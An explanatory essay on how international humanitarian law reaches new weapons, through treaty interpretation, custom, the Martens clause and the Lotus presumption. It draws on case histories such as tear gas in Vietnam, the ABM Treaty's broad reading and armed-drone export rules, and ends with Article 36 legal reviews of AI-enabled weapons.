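# How Existing Law Is Extended to New Weapons, from Submarines to Military AI

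## Two ways the law reaches a new weapon

International humanitarian law (IHL), also known as the law of war or the law of armed conflict, is the body of rules on how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they must spare. It binds every side, regardless of who started the war. States agreed on much of it before today's weapons existed, so a new weapon raises the question of whether the existing rules already cover it or states need to negotiate a rule for it. Governments have faced that question over submarines, bombers, poison gas, landmines and nuclear weapons, and now face it over weapons and targeting software that use artificial intelligence (AI).

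### Treaty and custom

IHL comes from treaties and custom. Some 58 multilateral treaties make up most of the written law, according to *The Law of Armed Conflict (International Humanitarian Law)*, a textbook chapter. Each binds only the states that have joined it. Every state has joined the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which protect the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians in enemy hands. Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty with the most detailed rules on attacks, has fewer members. *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* (Watts, 2015) put the number at 174. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it.

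Customary law consists of rules that bind states without a treaty because states generally follow them and accept them as law. An army that leaves wells unpoisoned because its government believes the law forbids poison adds to the custom, but an army that does so because it has no poison does not. Lawyers call the belief that the law requires a practice *opinio juris*, and they look for it in military manuals, legislation, court decisions and official statements.

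The fullest attempt to write the custom down is a 2005 study by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). According to Maritano's *Twenty years on* (2025), national researchers in nearly fifty countries reported on their own states' practice, and the ICRC's team added military manuals and archive material on nearly forty conflicts. The study identified 161 rules and found that 135 of them apply in civil wars as well as in wars between states, which matters because few treaty rules cover civil wars. The list is an expert reading of state practice, and governments can contest it. The United States, for instance, rejects the study's conclusion that custom forbids methods of warfare that cause widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment.

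A state can also object earlier, while a custom is still forming. Ticehurst (1997) explains in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* that a state that objects clearly enough at that stage can stay outside the new rule. The United States has gone further and argued that no custom on nuclear weapons could form over the objection of the states that own them. If that is right, the states that own a weapon have something close to a veto over any customary ban on it.

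### The basic rules

Four rules come up whenever states argue about a new weapon. Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians: an artillery crew may shell an ammunition depot but not the school across the road. Proportionality is the ban on attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated, so a commander may not level a full apartment block to kill one sentry on its roof. The test turns on what the commander expected, and a strike that kills more civilians than anyone could have foreseen may still be lawful. (In the law on when a state may go to war at all, the same word limits the scale of self-defence, which is a separate matter.)

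Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to verify targets and, as far as feasible, to reduce civilian harm. For example, a drone crew that would lose no military advantage by waiting must let the market next door close before striking a command post. The ban on unnecessary suffering protects combatants from weapons that aggravate their injuries without military need, such as shells whose fragments do not show up on X-rays. The International Court of Justice (1996), the UN's main court, counted distinction and this ban among the "cardinal principles" of IHL in an opinion on nuclear weapons.

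States agree on the principles but not on their content. Watts traces how the ban on unnecessary suffering was reworded over a century. The English text of the 1899 Hague Regulations, an early code for land warfare, banned weapons "of a nature to cause" such suffering. The 1907 English text changed this to "calculated to cause", although the official French text stayed the same. Under the first wording a lawyer examines what the weapon does to people, and under the second, what its designers intended. In 1997 the ICRC proposed medical criteria instead. One of them would have condemned any weapon that foreseeably killed more than 25 per cent of its victims in the field or more than 5 per cent in hospital. States objected that the data came from ICRC hospitals, where most of the wounded were civilians who had not received military first aid, and by 2001 the ICRC had dropped the project. As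 a result, each state mostly judges its own weapons.

Most of this law governs how an army uses a weapon, whatever the weapon is. An army may lawfully fire a rifle at a soldier but not at a child. A few weapons are unlawful whoever uses them, because nobody can aim them at a military target or contain their effects. Watts mentions incendiary bombs hung from free-floating balloons, and germs that spread beyond the people they first infect.

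Limiting the ownership of a weapon takes a different kind of rule from limiting its use. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that no rules limit the level of a state's armaments except those the state has accepted, and some governments cited that judgment to the court in the nuclear case. Existing principles can therefore restrict how an army uses a new weapon, but ending possession of it almost always takes a new treaty.

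### When no rule mentions the weapon

No treaty foresees everything, so drafters usually rely on the Martens clause, which keeps people under the protection of custom, humanity and public conscience where no specific rule exists. Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate, read out the declaration behind it at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, after talks had stalled over civilians who took up arms against an occupier. The large military powers wanted to treat them as criminals, liable to execution, and smaller states wanted to recognise them as lawful combatants. The conference adopted neither position and left such civilians to the general principles. Later treaties repeated the clause, and it appears in the first article of Additional Protocol I.

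States and lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds. On the narrowest reading, it serves only as a reminder that customary law continues to apply after states adopt a treaty. Britain took that view in the nuclear case, and said that a critic of the weapons still had to find a customary rule against them. On the widest reading, humanity and public conscience are legal standards in their own right. Judge Shahabuddeen, who dissented in that case, argued that a clause that only pointed to other rules would lay down nothing itself, and he took UN General Assembly resolutions as evidence of what the public conscience condemns. The obvious objection is that public conscience is too vague to base a rule on. Ticehurst sympathises with the wide reading because it gives a voice to states without powerful armies. Watts thinks the narrower readings probably prevail, and the positions of the nuclear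 powers support that.

The opposite starting point comes from a court case about a shipping accident. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with the Turkish collier *Boz-Kourt* on the high seas, breaking the collier in two and killing eight Turkish nationals. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested Lieutenant Demons, the French officer of the watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France argued that Turkey could not prosecute without a rule of international law that authorised it. Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of today's International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey. The judges reasoned that States make the law that binds them by their own free will, and that "restrictions upon the independence of States cannot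 therefore be presumed".

Lawyers have since drawn from the judgment a general presumption that international law permits whatever it does not prohibit. Under this presumption, anyone who calls a new weapon unlawful has to name the treaty or custom that forbids it. Serdy (2026), who defends the judgment, concedes that it now meets near-universal disapproval, and states reversed its result on ship collisions by treaty from 1952 onwards. But Serdy, a former government official, estimates that about 98 per cent of the time states take the underlying view that they are subject only to rules they have consented to. Serdy adds that the lack of a ban on an act does not excuse breaking another rule while doing it. A state that may lawfully own a new missile still violates IHL if it fires the missile at a village.

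The general principles of IHL are customary and apply to every weapon, so a state cannot rely on the *Lotus* presumption to avoid them. No state in the nuclear case claimed that a weapon's newness put it outside IHL. The Martens clause and *Lotus* therefore conflict mainly over a weapon that an army could use within all the basic rules but that many people find abhorrent. On the *Lotus* view, such a weapon is lawful until states ban it, whereas on the widest reading of the Martens clause, the abhorrence could itself make it unlawful.

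### Extension and new instruments

Extension means applying a rule written before a weapon existed to that weapon, without agreeing on a new binding text. Watts calls the general principles "a form of standing consent", meaning that states that accepted them once have accepted them for every later weapon. The old rule applies from the day the weapon appears, and if it is customary law, it also applies to governments that would never sign a new treaty. It may even have an effect before the weapon exists. Jensen, in *Emerging Technologies and LOAC Signaling*, argues that governments can learn from the existing law of armed conflict (LOAC) which technologies to turn into weapons and how, and that they did so with balloons, submarines, aeroplanes and nuclear weapons. The drawback is the vagueness that Watts documents, because a government that applies a loose rule to its own weapon has every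 reason to find the weapon lawful.

A new instrument is a binding treaty or non-binding declaration that states negotiate for a particular weapon or practice. Its drafters can name the weapon, set a rule that soldiers can follow, and cover production and transfer as well as use. But negotiations take years and need willing states, and a treaty does not bind states that don't join it.

Many cases mix the two. A new treaty may only restate an old rule, as when the Hague Regulations of 1899 banned poison, which Greek and medieval custom had long forbidden. Other treaties settle an argument about what the old rule meant. In the early 1970s government experts agreed that distinction forbade the indiscriminate use of any weapon, but disagreed on whether it could make a weapon itself unlawful. Additional Protocol I settled the question in 1977 by classing as indiscriminate any attack with a weapon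 that the attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. A treaty can also become custom. The Nuremberg tribunal treated the Hague Regulations of 1907 as a statement of customary law. The two routes are therefore hard to compare, since the restraint that follows a treaty may result as much from the older rule as from the treaty.

### How to tell whether states keep a rule

Compliance is the extent to which states do what a rule requires, and it can be judged by use in war, by possession and production, and by participation. Use in war is the most direct evidence, because it shows whether armies that had the weapon kept to the rule when fighting came. Possession and production show whether governments stopped making the weapon and destroyed their stocks. Participation shows which states have joined a treaty, and above all whether those that make or rely on the weapon have joined,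 since a treaty can have 150 members and no major producer. An existing rule extended to a new weapon has no membership to count and seldom affects stocks, so conduct in war is nearly the only test of compliance with it.

That conduct is hard to interpret. Civilians made up about 5 per cent of casualties in the First World War, 50 per cent in the Second and 70 to 80 per cent in Vietnam, according to a 1975 estimate that Watts cites. The rise does not prove that armies broke the rule of distinction more often, because lawful attacks also kill civilians and weapons and battlefields had changed.

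A lack of violations can also mislead. If a weapon works badly, costs too much or endangers the troops who carry it, no army will want it, and a ban on it will go unbroken without having restrained anyone. Non-use is hard to interpret even for weapons that states want. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some governments have taken this as a sign that states believe such use is illegal. Others told the International Court of Justice that the occasion had never arisen. Better evidence for a rule comes from wars in which an army had the weapon and a use for it but held back, and in which fear of retaliation does not explain the restraint equally well.

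### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives this as the common description, though states still dispute the wording. A drone that circles over an area, compares radar signals with a stored list and dives on a match fits this description. A missile that a soldier locks on to a particular tank does not, because the soldier chose the target.

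An AI decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets for people who then decide whether to attack. It might, for example, search intercepted calls and drone video and produce a list of suspected fighters for an officer. The officer legally makes the decision, but one who approves each name within seconds may add little to it, and the difference between the two kinds of system then becomes small.

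The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. Its parties decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led the work since 2017. Its central question is whether autonomous weapons need new regulation, binding or not, beyond the IHL that already applies to them.

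## How an old rule is read to cover a new weapon

Extending an old rule usually follows the same steps. A state fields a weapon that no treaty names. A military lawyer, a rival government or the ICRC classifies it by analogy with a weapon the law already covers, and the analogy brings in the rules for the older weapon. Other states accept the classification, contest it or stay silent. Their conduct over the following years may settle the question.

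Distinction and proportionality apply to every weapon, so extending them to a new one requires no analogy. Other rules cover only a category, such as gas or missiles, and whether they apply to a new weapon can depend on what it is compared to. A large armed drone resembles an aeroplane without a pilot, but it also resembles a cruise missile that returns to base. A state that classes the drone as an aircraft can export it much as it exports fighter jets, while one that classes it as a missile may have promised to refuse nearly every sale. Neither comparison is false, so the argument is about which features the drafters of the rule wanted to control.

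Lawyers also use the maxim *ejusdem generis* ("of the same kind"), under which a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those before it. In 1931 the US Supreme Court applied it in the case of a man who had moved a stolen aeroplane from one state to another. The statute covered automobiles, trucks, wagons, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but everything else on the list travels on land, so the Court held that the statute did not cover aeroplanes. The same reasoning can narrow a treaty that names some weapons and then adds "or other".

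### The rules of treaty interpretation

The general rules for interpreting treaties are in Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The convention does not formally govern older treaties, but courts treat these two articles as customary law and apply them to those treaties too.

Under Article 31, an interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in good faith, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take account of any later agreement between the parties about the meaning, and of later practice that shows such an agreement. Article 32 lets the interpreter consult the drafting record, but only to confirm a meaning or to choose one where the words are ambiguous or lead to an absurd result. A government that dislikes the plain meaning therefore has a reason to call the words ambiguous, because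 it could then use the drafting record to argue for a different one.

The hard question in applying a treaty to a new weapon is whether a word keeps the meaning it had at signature. The International Court of Justice faced this question in 2009 in a dispute over an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica a right to navigate the San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" had meant trade in goods. The Court held that it now included carrying tourists, because the parties had chosen a generic term for a treaty with no end date and must have expected its meaning to change. "Gases" and "weapons" are also generic terms, so they are easier to extend to new weapons than a definition that lists the equipment of its day.

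Later practice under a treaty must meet a strict test to show that the parties agree on the treaty's meaning. In 2014 the International Court of Justice declined to treat certain resolutions of the International Whaling Commission as an agreed interpretation of the whaling convention because Japan, a party, had not supported them. A majority of parties can therefore record its reading of a treaty without binding the minority.

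### Manuals and statements of position

Much interpretation happens outside any court, including in the military manuals where governments interpret the law for their own forces. In its 1956 manual, the US Army treated the general principles of the Hague Conventions of 1907 as binding custom, but told soldiers that the United States was party to no treaty in force that restricted the use of gas.

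Governments also state positions in UN debates and in letters to legislators. Even a claim to an exemption can strengthen the rule. US officials answered charges over Vietnam by arguing that the ban on gas warfare did not include tear gas. Bunn (1969), in *Banning Poison Gas and Germ Warfare*, pointed out that this argument implied that the United States had to observe the rest of the ban. In 1967 the State Department went further and told a congressman that the basic rule had become customary law.

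Where states have published little, groups of experts sometimes write a manual. The members, usually law professors and serving or former military lawyers, take part in a personal capacity. They agree on short numbered rules and add a commentary explaining their reasoning and disagreements. Examples are the 1994 San Remo Manual on naval warfare, a 2009 manual on air and missile warfare and the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations. The manuals are not binding, but they matter because a legal adviser with a day to answer a question will use a printed rule, and because a government can adopt the rules it likes without having negotiated them. A weakness of this method is that the organisers choose the experts, who can agree on a point that governments have avoided for decades. If governments then say nothing about the manual, their silence is weak evidence that they agree, since nobody asked them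 to consent.

### Tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibits the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases" and of analogous liquids, materials and devices. The equally authentic French text has *similaires* (similar) where the English has "other". Read alone, the English could cover every gas, while the French seems to cover only gases that resemble the ones named. The dispute over tear gas is about whether it is "similar" to poison gas, since it makes soldiers weep and drives them into the open but seldom kills.

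Bunn, an American lawyer, looked for an answer in the drafting record. "Other" had to include something beyond asphyxiating and poisonous gases, and the clearest candidate was mustard gas, which experts in the 1920s put in neither class. But a League of Nations report of 1924 had grouped mustard gas with tear gas as an irritant, so the example supports both sides. The phrase came from the Treaty of Versailles, where a drafting committee had replaced "similar" with "other", apparently without considering the change important. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, an advisory committee to the US delegation wanted to ban all gases, "whether toxic or nontoxic". Secretary of State Hughes offered the Versailles wording instead. No delegate is on record as mentioning tear gas in 1925, and Bunn thought that delegates who meant to ban a gas that police forces used would at least have discussed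 it.

Britain tried to clear up the ambiguity in November 1930 by telling a disarmament commission that it considered tear gas prohibited in war and asking whether others agreed. According to the Meselson Archive's *The Position of Various Nations During the Interwar Period* (1969), eleven governments agreed, including France, Japan, Italy and the Soviet Union. The United States wanted further study, and its delegate doubted that governments would give up using against an enemy what they used on their own citizens. Most of the 27 governments represented kept silent. Two years later a committee with American members unanimously recommended a ban that expressly included tear gas, but the ban was meant for a new disarmament treaty, which never came into force. The recommendation is therefore good evidence of what states wanted then, but weaker evidence of what they had agreed in 1925.

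The question returned when American troops began to use tear gas widely in Vietnam in 1965, alongside aircraft that sprayed herbicides on forests and crops. Hungary charged at the UN in 1966 that both practices violated the protocol, which the United States had signed but not ratified. The United States replied that it was unreasonable to forbid soldiers an agent that governments commonly used against their own rioters. This analogy with policing fitted some uses, such as clearing civilians out of a bunker, but fitted others badly. The State Department's *Report on the Geneva Protocol of 1925*, a secret study that an interagency group wrote in 1971, described a North Vietnamese regiment that had held out for two days against artillery and B-52 bombers until two helicopter loads of tear gas grenades dislodged it. In the same study, officials at the State Department and the arms control agency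 objected to the analogy because a government's use of gas at home is limited by what its citizens will tolerate and carries no risk that the other side will answer with nerve gas.

The herbicide question was different, because no chemical herbicides existed in 1925 and their target was plants. To cover them, an interpreter had to read the protocol's general words in light of later developments. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Question of Chemical and Bacteriological (Biological) Weapons* did this. It declared unlawful any chemical agent of warfare used for its direct toxic effects on "man, animals or plants", and said the rule applied "regardless of any technical developments". The General Assembly adopted it on 16 December 1969 by 80 votes to 3, with 36 abstentions. The United States, Australia and Portugal voted against.

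The vote was less decisive among the states that had joined the protocol. According to the 1971 study, 51 of the protocol's 98 parties voted for the resolution, 2 voted against and 30 abstained, including most of Western Europe. The others were absent or outside the UN. Under the test that the Court later applied to whaling, this was a majority view and fell short of an agreed interpretation. The United States argued that the Assembly should not interpret treaties, and some of its allies then moved towards the American reading. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, Britain announced in 1970 that it still regarded tear gas as covered but that CS, the type in use in Vietnam, was less harmful than the older gases and fell outside the ban. Japan, which had agreed with Britain in 1930, now held that the protocol did not cover tear gas at all.

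Pressure from the US Senate did work, because President Nixon needed its consent to ratify the protocol. The Foreign Relations Committee refused to act while the administration insisted on excluding tear gas and herbicides. The deadlock lasted until 1974, when the Ford administration agreed to give up most first use and the committee agreed not to contest the legal interpretation. In *Executive Order 11850*, President Ford (1975) accordingly renounced first use of herbicides in war, except to clear vegetation in and around US bases. He also renounced first use of riot control agents "except in defensive military modes to save lives", for example against rioting prisoners or when an enemy hides behind civilians.

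Ford made the renunciation "as a matter of national policy", so the United States never conceded that the law required it. American herbicide operations had already stopped in May 1971 under domestic and foreign criticism, and his order therefore mainly formalised a restraint that political pressure had produced. In 1993 the Chemical Weapons Convention settled more of the argument by forbidding riot control agents "as a method of warfare", but it left room for dispute. In 2003 President George W. Bush authorised their use in Iraq in specific circumstances. The Arms Control Association's *Military Authorized to Use Riot Control Agents in Iraq* (2003) reported that the Pentagon called this lawful, while many experts thought that using them in a military operation would breach the convention.

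### The broad reading of the ABM Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, to deter a first strike by leaving each country exposed to the other's retaliation. Although it was an arms control treaty and not part of IHL, it raised the same problem of applying old words to new technology. Article V barred both countries from developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Article II defined an ABM system as one that counters strategic missiles in flight, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. A side text, Agreed Statement D, provided that if systems "based on other physical principles" appeared later, the two governments would discuss limits on them.

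In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence that might include lasers in space. Under the established interpretation, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned developing and testing such a system. On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, announced on television that the treaty permitted both and banned only deployment.

Supporters of this "broad" reading argued that Article II listed the technology of 1972 and that the treaty's bans applied only to that technology. In their view, anything new fell under Statement D, which restricted only deployment. *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987), a paper in the CIA's files, argued that Statement D would be unnecessary if the treaty's articles already covered future systems. Defenders of the "narrow" reading replied that "currently" marked the list as a set of examples. They said Statement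 D was still needed because the treaty let each side develop and test fixed, land-based systems, and without the statement a side might have claimed a right to deploy a land-based laser.

Both sides could find support in the drafting record. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty and now advised Reagan, wrote to McFarlane the day after the broadcast. Nitze's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* said the record showed that the United States had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviet Union had resisted them. American lawyers were thus using Soviet resistance to argue that the United States was free of a limit it had itself proposed. *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement* (De Tar, 1988) examined the negotiations, the Senate's ratification hearings and the parties' later conduct, and concluded that both governments had meant to ban development and testing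 of future systems too.

Nitze also pointed out that if the United States read single sentences in isolation to free its own programme, it would weaken its case against a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. Washington was accusing Moscow of breaking the treaty with that radar. The accusation depended on reading an exception for space-tracking radars in the light of the whole treaty, while the Soviet defence depended on reading the exception by itself.

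Within days Reagan decided that the broad reading was legally justified but that the programme would keep to the narrow one for the time being. The dispute continued at the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, where the two governments disagreed over how far the United States could test outside the laboratory. In 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that went beyond the narrow reading. Meanwhile, some officials floated a reading "broader than the broad interpretation", according to a State Department record. In the department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Nitze and John Rhinelander, another of the negotiators, agree that both camps were missing the real issue, which was what counted as a "component". Nitze had discussed with a Soviet counterpart a list of technologies with a numerical threshold for each, as the treaty already had for radars. Agreed thresholds would have replaced the argument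 over what the word meant.

The United States dropped the broad reading under the Clinton administration, which told the Senate on 13 July 1993 that it accepted the narrow interpretation (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The administration also asked the other parties to agree on where the treaty's limits stopped, so that it could build defences against shorter-range missiles. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty and no longer had to interpret it.

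### Large drones and the missile regime

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members. It is not a treaty, and each member applies its guidelines through its own export law. The strictest category covers rockets and unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, and members commit to a "strong presumption to deny" exports of them. Unlike the Geneva Protocol, which does not mention tear gas, the regime's list names cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones. A large armed drone such as the American MQ-9 Reaper exceeds both thresholds.

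American officials argued that the drafters had been thinking of one-way weapons and that the old standard handed the market to China, which is not a member and was selling armed drones in the Middle East. They asked the other members to exempt slower drones, but the regime works by consensus and no agreement came. In July 2020 the Trump administration invoked its national discretion and announced that it would treat selected drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres per hour as if they belonged to the regime's less restricted category, where members decide case by case. The definition does not mention speed. The limit has some logic because it separates a Reaper from most cruise missiles, but a slow aircraft can still deliver a heavy warhead.

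Later that year the administration notified Congress of a proposed sale of up to 18 MQ-9B drones to the United Arab Emirates, but the sale stalled. In September 2025 the second Trump administration dropped the effort to carve out a subset and said it would review exports of large drones as it does those of crewed fighter aircraft. Over five years, the United States had gone from comparing large drones to slow missiles to comparing them to aeroplanes, without any change in the wording of the list.

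Critics worry less about the Reaper itself than about the precedent. Any government that wants to sell a listed system, including Russia, another member of the regime, can now cite the American decision to justify reclassifying the system domestically.

### What makes a reading hold

The parties to a treaty have joint authority to interpret it. Each may announce its own view, but that view does not bind the others. Britain relied on this in 1969 when it argued that only parties to the Geneva Protocol could interpret it, which would have excluded the United States as well as most of its newer critics. In practice, each government also decides what its own forces may do in the meantime, so a contested reading can govern conduct for years. In the ABM case, Moscow's objection kept the dispute going, but Congress could check the executive because it controlled the money for the tests. The senators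 had also consented to the treaty on the basis of the executive's explanation of it, and many denied that a later president could replace that explanation.

A court could settle such disputes, but it usually needs the consent of the states concerned. In 1971 Senator Edward Brooke proposed that the United States accept a ruling by the International Court of Justice on tear gas and herbicides. In its report, the State Department predicted that an opinion would "probably be adverse" on tear gas at least, and the administration did not ask for one. The prediction is significant evidence about the legal merits because it came from officials of the government whose reading was at stake. No court is available for the missile regime because there is no treaty obligation to enforce.

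Whether silence counts as consent depends on what a state was silent about. The Vienna Convention generally treats parties as having accepted another state's reservation to a treaty if they don't object within twelve months. Interpretations have no such deadline. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts such rules, concluded in 2018 that silence may amount to acceptance of a practice when the circumstances call for a reaction. Britain's 1930 inquiry called for one about as directly as diplomacy allows, yet lawyers still disagreed forty years later about what the silent majority had accepted. The states that did speak were not held to their words either, as Japan's reversal showed. A government that wants its reading of the law on a new weapon to last therefore has to keep restating it, and a government that objects has to do so on the record, before other armies base their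 practice on its silence.

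## The legal review of a weapon before it is fielded

Governments usually interpret the law for a new weapon inside a defence ministry, before any other state has seen the weapon and could object. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I sets out the only procedure that obliges states to apply existing law to new weapons.

When states negotiated the protocol in the 1970s, some proposed an international mechanism to assess new weapons, according to Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). The proposal won little support, and the drafters left the assessment to each state. Government experts who prepared the talks were already discussing the "automation of the battlefield", along with lasers, microwaves and radiological weapons.

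### What Article 36 requires

The article applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The duty applies in peacetime too and starts when the state begins to study the weapon, although an early review can be brief.

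The drafters of Article 36 did not define "weapon", "means of warfare" or "method of warfare". *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) defines a weapon as an instrument for attacks, and a means of warfare as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method is a planned way of using either, such as high-altitude bombing or sending drones in swarms.

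A state that buys a weapon must review it even if the seller has already done so, because sellers can exaggerate accuracy and the buyer may plan to use the weapon differently. Britain reviews equipment itself even when an ally already has it in service.

Each state also decides who reviews its weapons. According to the ICRC, some have committees with members from the defence ministry, the armed forces and the foreign ministry, while others leave it to a ministry department or to the senior lawyer of one of the armed services. Buchan thinks a commander in the field could review a simple weapon with a legal adviser's help, but doubts that they would have the technical knowledge to review AI.

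### Who has to review, and why the United States does

Article 36 binds the protocol's parties, which include most of the world's states but not the United States or Israel. It is hard to establish whether customary law imposes the same duty on every state. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few non-parties remain whose conduct could show that the rule exists independently of the treaty. Lawyers call this the Baxter paradox.

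The United States and Israel are the only non-parties known to review their weapons, and neither accepts a customary duty to do so. Watts describes American reviews as carrying out a customary obligation, but the US government told the experts in Geneva that it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". Custom depends on what states accept as law, so the government's denial is better evidence than Watts's description. Israel has called reviews the "best instrument" for ensuring that a state uses only lawful weapons, but does not call them obligatory.

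The ICRC bases a duty to review weapons on the Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined and which require states to "respect and to ensure respect" for their rules. Buchan agrees that a state can hardly do that without checking a weapon before its troops use it. But this duty would be narrower, covering only IHL and starting after the study stage.

The United States has practical reasons to review weapons even though Article 36 does not bind it. Customary IHL does, and a review can show that using a weapon would violate that law before soldiers use it. Buchan describes reviews as a way to manage risk, both for the state, which could be responsible for violations, and for its soldiers, who could face prosecution. US Defense Department policy therefore requires a legal review when the armed forces acquire a weapon, and each service has its own regulations. Because this is only policy,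 Washington can narrow it without breaching Article 36. The policy already covers less than the article, since it applies to weapons and weapon systems but not to all means and methods of warfare.

### The questions a reviewer asks

Article 36 prescribes no method of review, but Buchan sets out the steps that follow from its wording. They are easier to follow with an example, such as a loitering munition, a drone that circles until its software finds a target and then dives on it.

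The reviewer first checks whether the article covers the item. A flying warhead plainly counts as a weapon, so the reviewer next looks for a specific ban. The munition would fail if it carried poison gas, or if it scattered bomblets and the state had joined the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. A state outside that convention could approve the bomblet design, because reviewers apply only the law that binds their own state. That law includes more than IHL, so a system that watches a whole city may also raise questions about the right to privacy.

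If no specific ban covers the weapon, the reviewer turns to the general rules. To judge unnecessary suffering, the reviewer compares the expected injuries with the military purpose, using medical and ballistic evidence. An ordinary explosive warhead would normally pass. The reviewer then asks whether the munition is inherently indiscriminate, meaning either that it cannot be aimed at a specific military objective or that its effects cannot be contained. Few weapons fail this test. A munition that mistakes buses for army trucks in a city may still identify tanks in an empty desert, so it is not unlawful everywhere. The reviewer judges the weapon's normal or expected use and need not foresee every misuse.

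Whether the Martens clause belongs in the review is disputed. On a broad reading, a reviewer could reject a machine that selects people to kill, however accurate it was, because it offended humanity or the public conscience. The United States told a Geneva meeting in 2015 that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon". Buchan finds too little state practice to support using the clause as a separate test and would use it only to help interpret other rules.

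For autonomous weapons, the conditions of use matter most. Because the article refers to "some or all circumstances", a reviewer who finds a weapon lawful only in certain settings has to say so, and the armed forces should write the limits into their rules of engagement or operating procedures. Australia's guide lets reviewers approve a weapon as generally lawful subject to listed "employment considerations". Buchan suggests, for example, that a reviewer should approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against structures and empty vehicles but not people.

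### How many states review, and what they publish

In 2019 The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* reported that fewer than 20 countries were known to review new weapons, and that Australia and New Zealand were the only ones on record in the Asia-Pacific. Buchan still relies on the same figure in 2026. The protocol has more than 170 parties, so most of them are probably in breach of Article 36.

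The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2015) found that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. The UK government (2016), which wanted to spread good practice, reported that fourteen states took part in a forum on reviews in 2015. The *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) used a questionnaire to describe the procedures of nine states: the United States, New Zealand and seven in Europe, among them Britain, Germany and Sweden. In a 2017 report, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement called progress on reviews "slow".

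Lauren Sanders and Rosie Cavdarski read all the written submissions that states made to the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons between 2013 and 2023. In *State Submissions on the Legal Review of AWS and Possible Good Practices* (Lieber Institute, 2024), they report that legal reviews are "far from universal" and that states' positions on them had barely developed over the decade.

These figures depend on what states disclose as well as what they do. A state may review its weapons without telling anyone, or have a detailed written procedure and apply it loosely. Governments mostly publish their procedures. For instance, a Belgian officer explained on an ICRC blog in 2016 that Belgium reviews both lethal and non-lethal weapons, including old ones after modifications that change their function. Completed reviews usually stay classified. Watts cites a rare published example, a 1997 American review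 of a combat shotgun.

According to the ICRC, other parties to the protocol can ask a state about its internal procedures. Article 36 itself gives them no way to require an answer.

### What learning systems do to the procedure

A reviewer relies on test results. Trials on a firing range show fairly well how an artillery shell will perform in war, but software trained on examples may fail when the battlefield differs from its training data. Buchan points out that the data may be incomplete, biased or artificially generated, and that engineers often cannot explain why a neural network reached a particular result, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".

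The gap between test results and performance in the field is older than modern AI. *New capabilities in warfare* (Backstrom and Henderson, 2013) cites a 2008 report in which advisers to the US Defense Department found that automatic target recognition worked in the laboratory but was unreliable on real data. Recognition software has improved enormously since then, but a reviewer still has to know how closely the test conditions matched those in which the weapon will operate. An enemy can also deceive the software, for example by altering a school bus so that the system classifies it as a military transport.

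Buchan would require technical experts to show that a system is predictable, explainable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewer could allow it only in defence, in stable surroundings or under direct human control, and should reject it if those limits are inadequate.

Software updates create another difficulty, because Article 36 covers "new" weapons and software changes constantly. Buchan would require another review only after a material change. Making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but altering defensive software so that it pursued attackers into their own networks would. Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano propose a similar test in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). They borrow it from the Tallinn Manual on cyber operations, which calls for a new review after "significant changes" but not minor ones. They concede that the line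 between the two is hard to draw.

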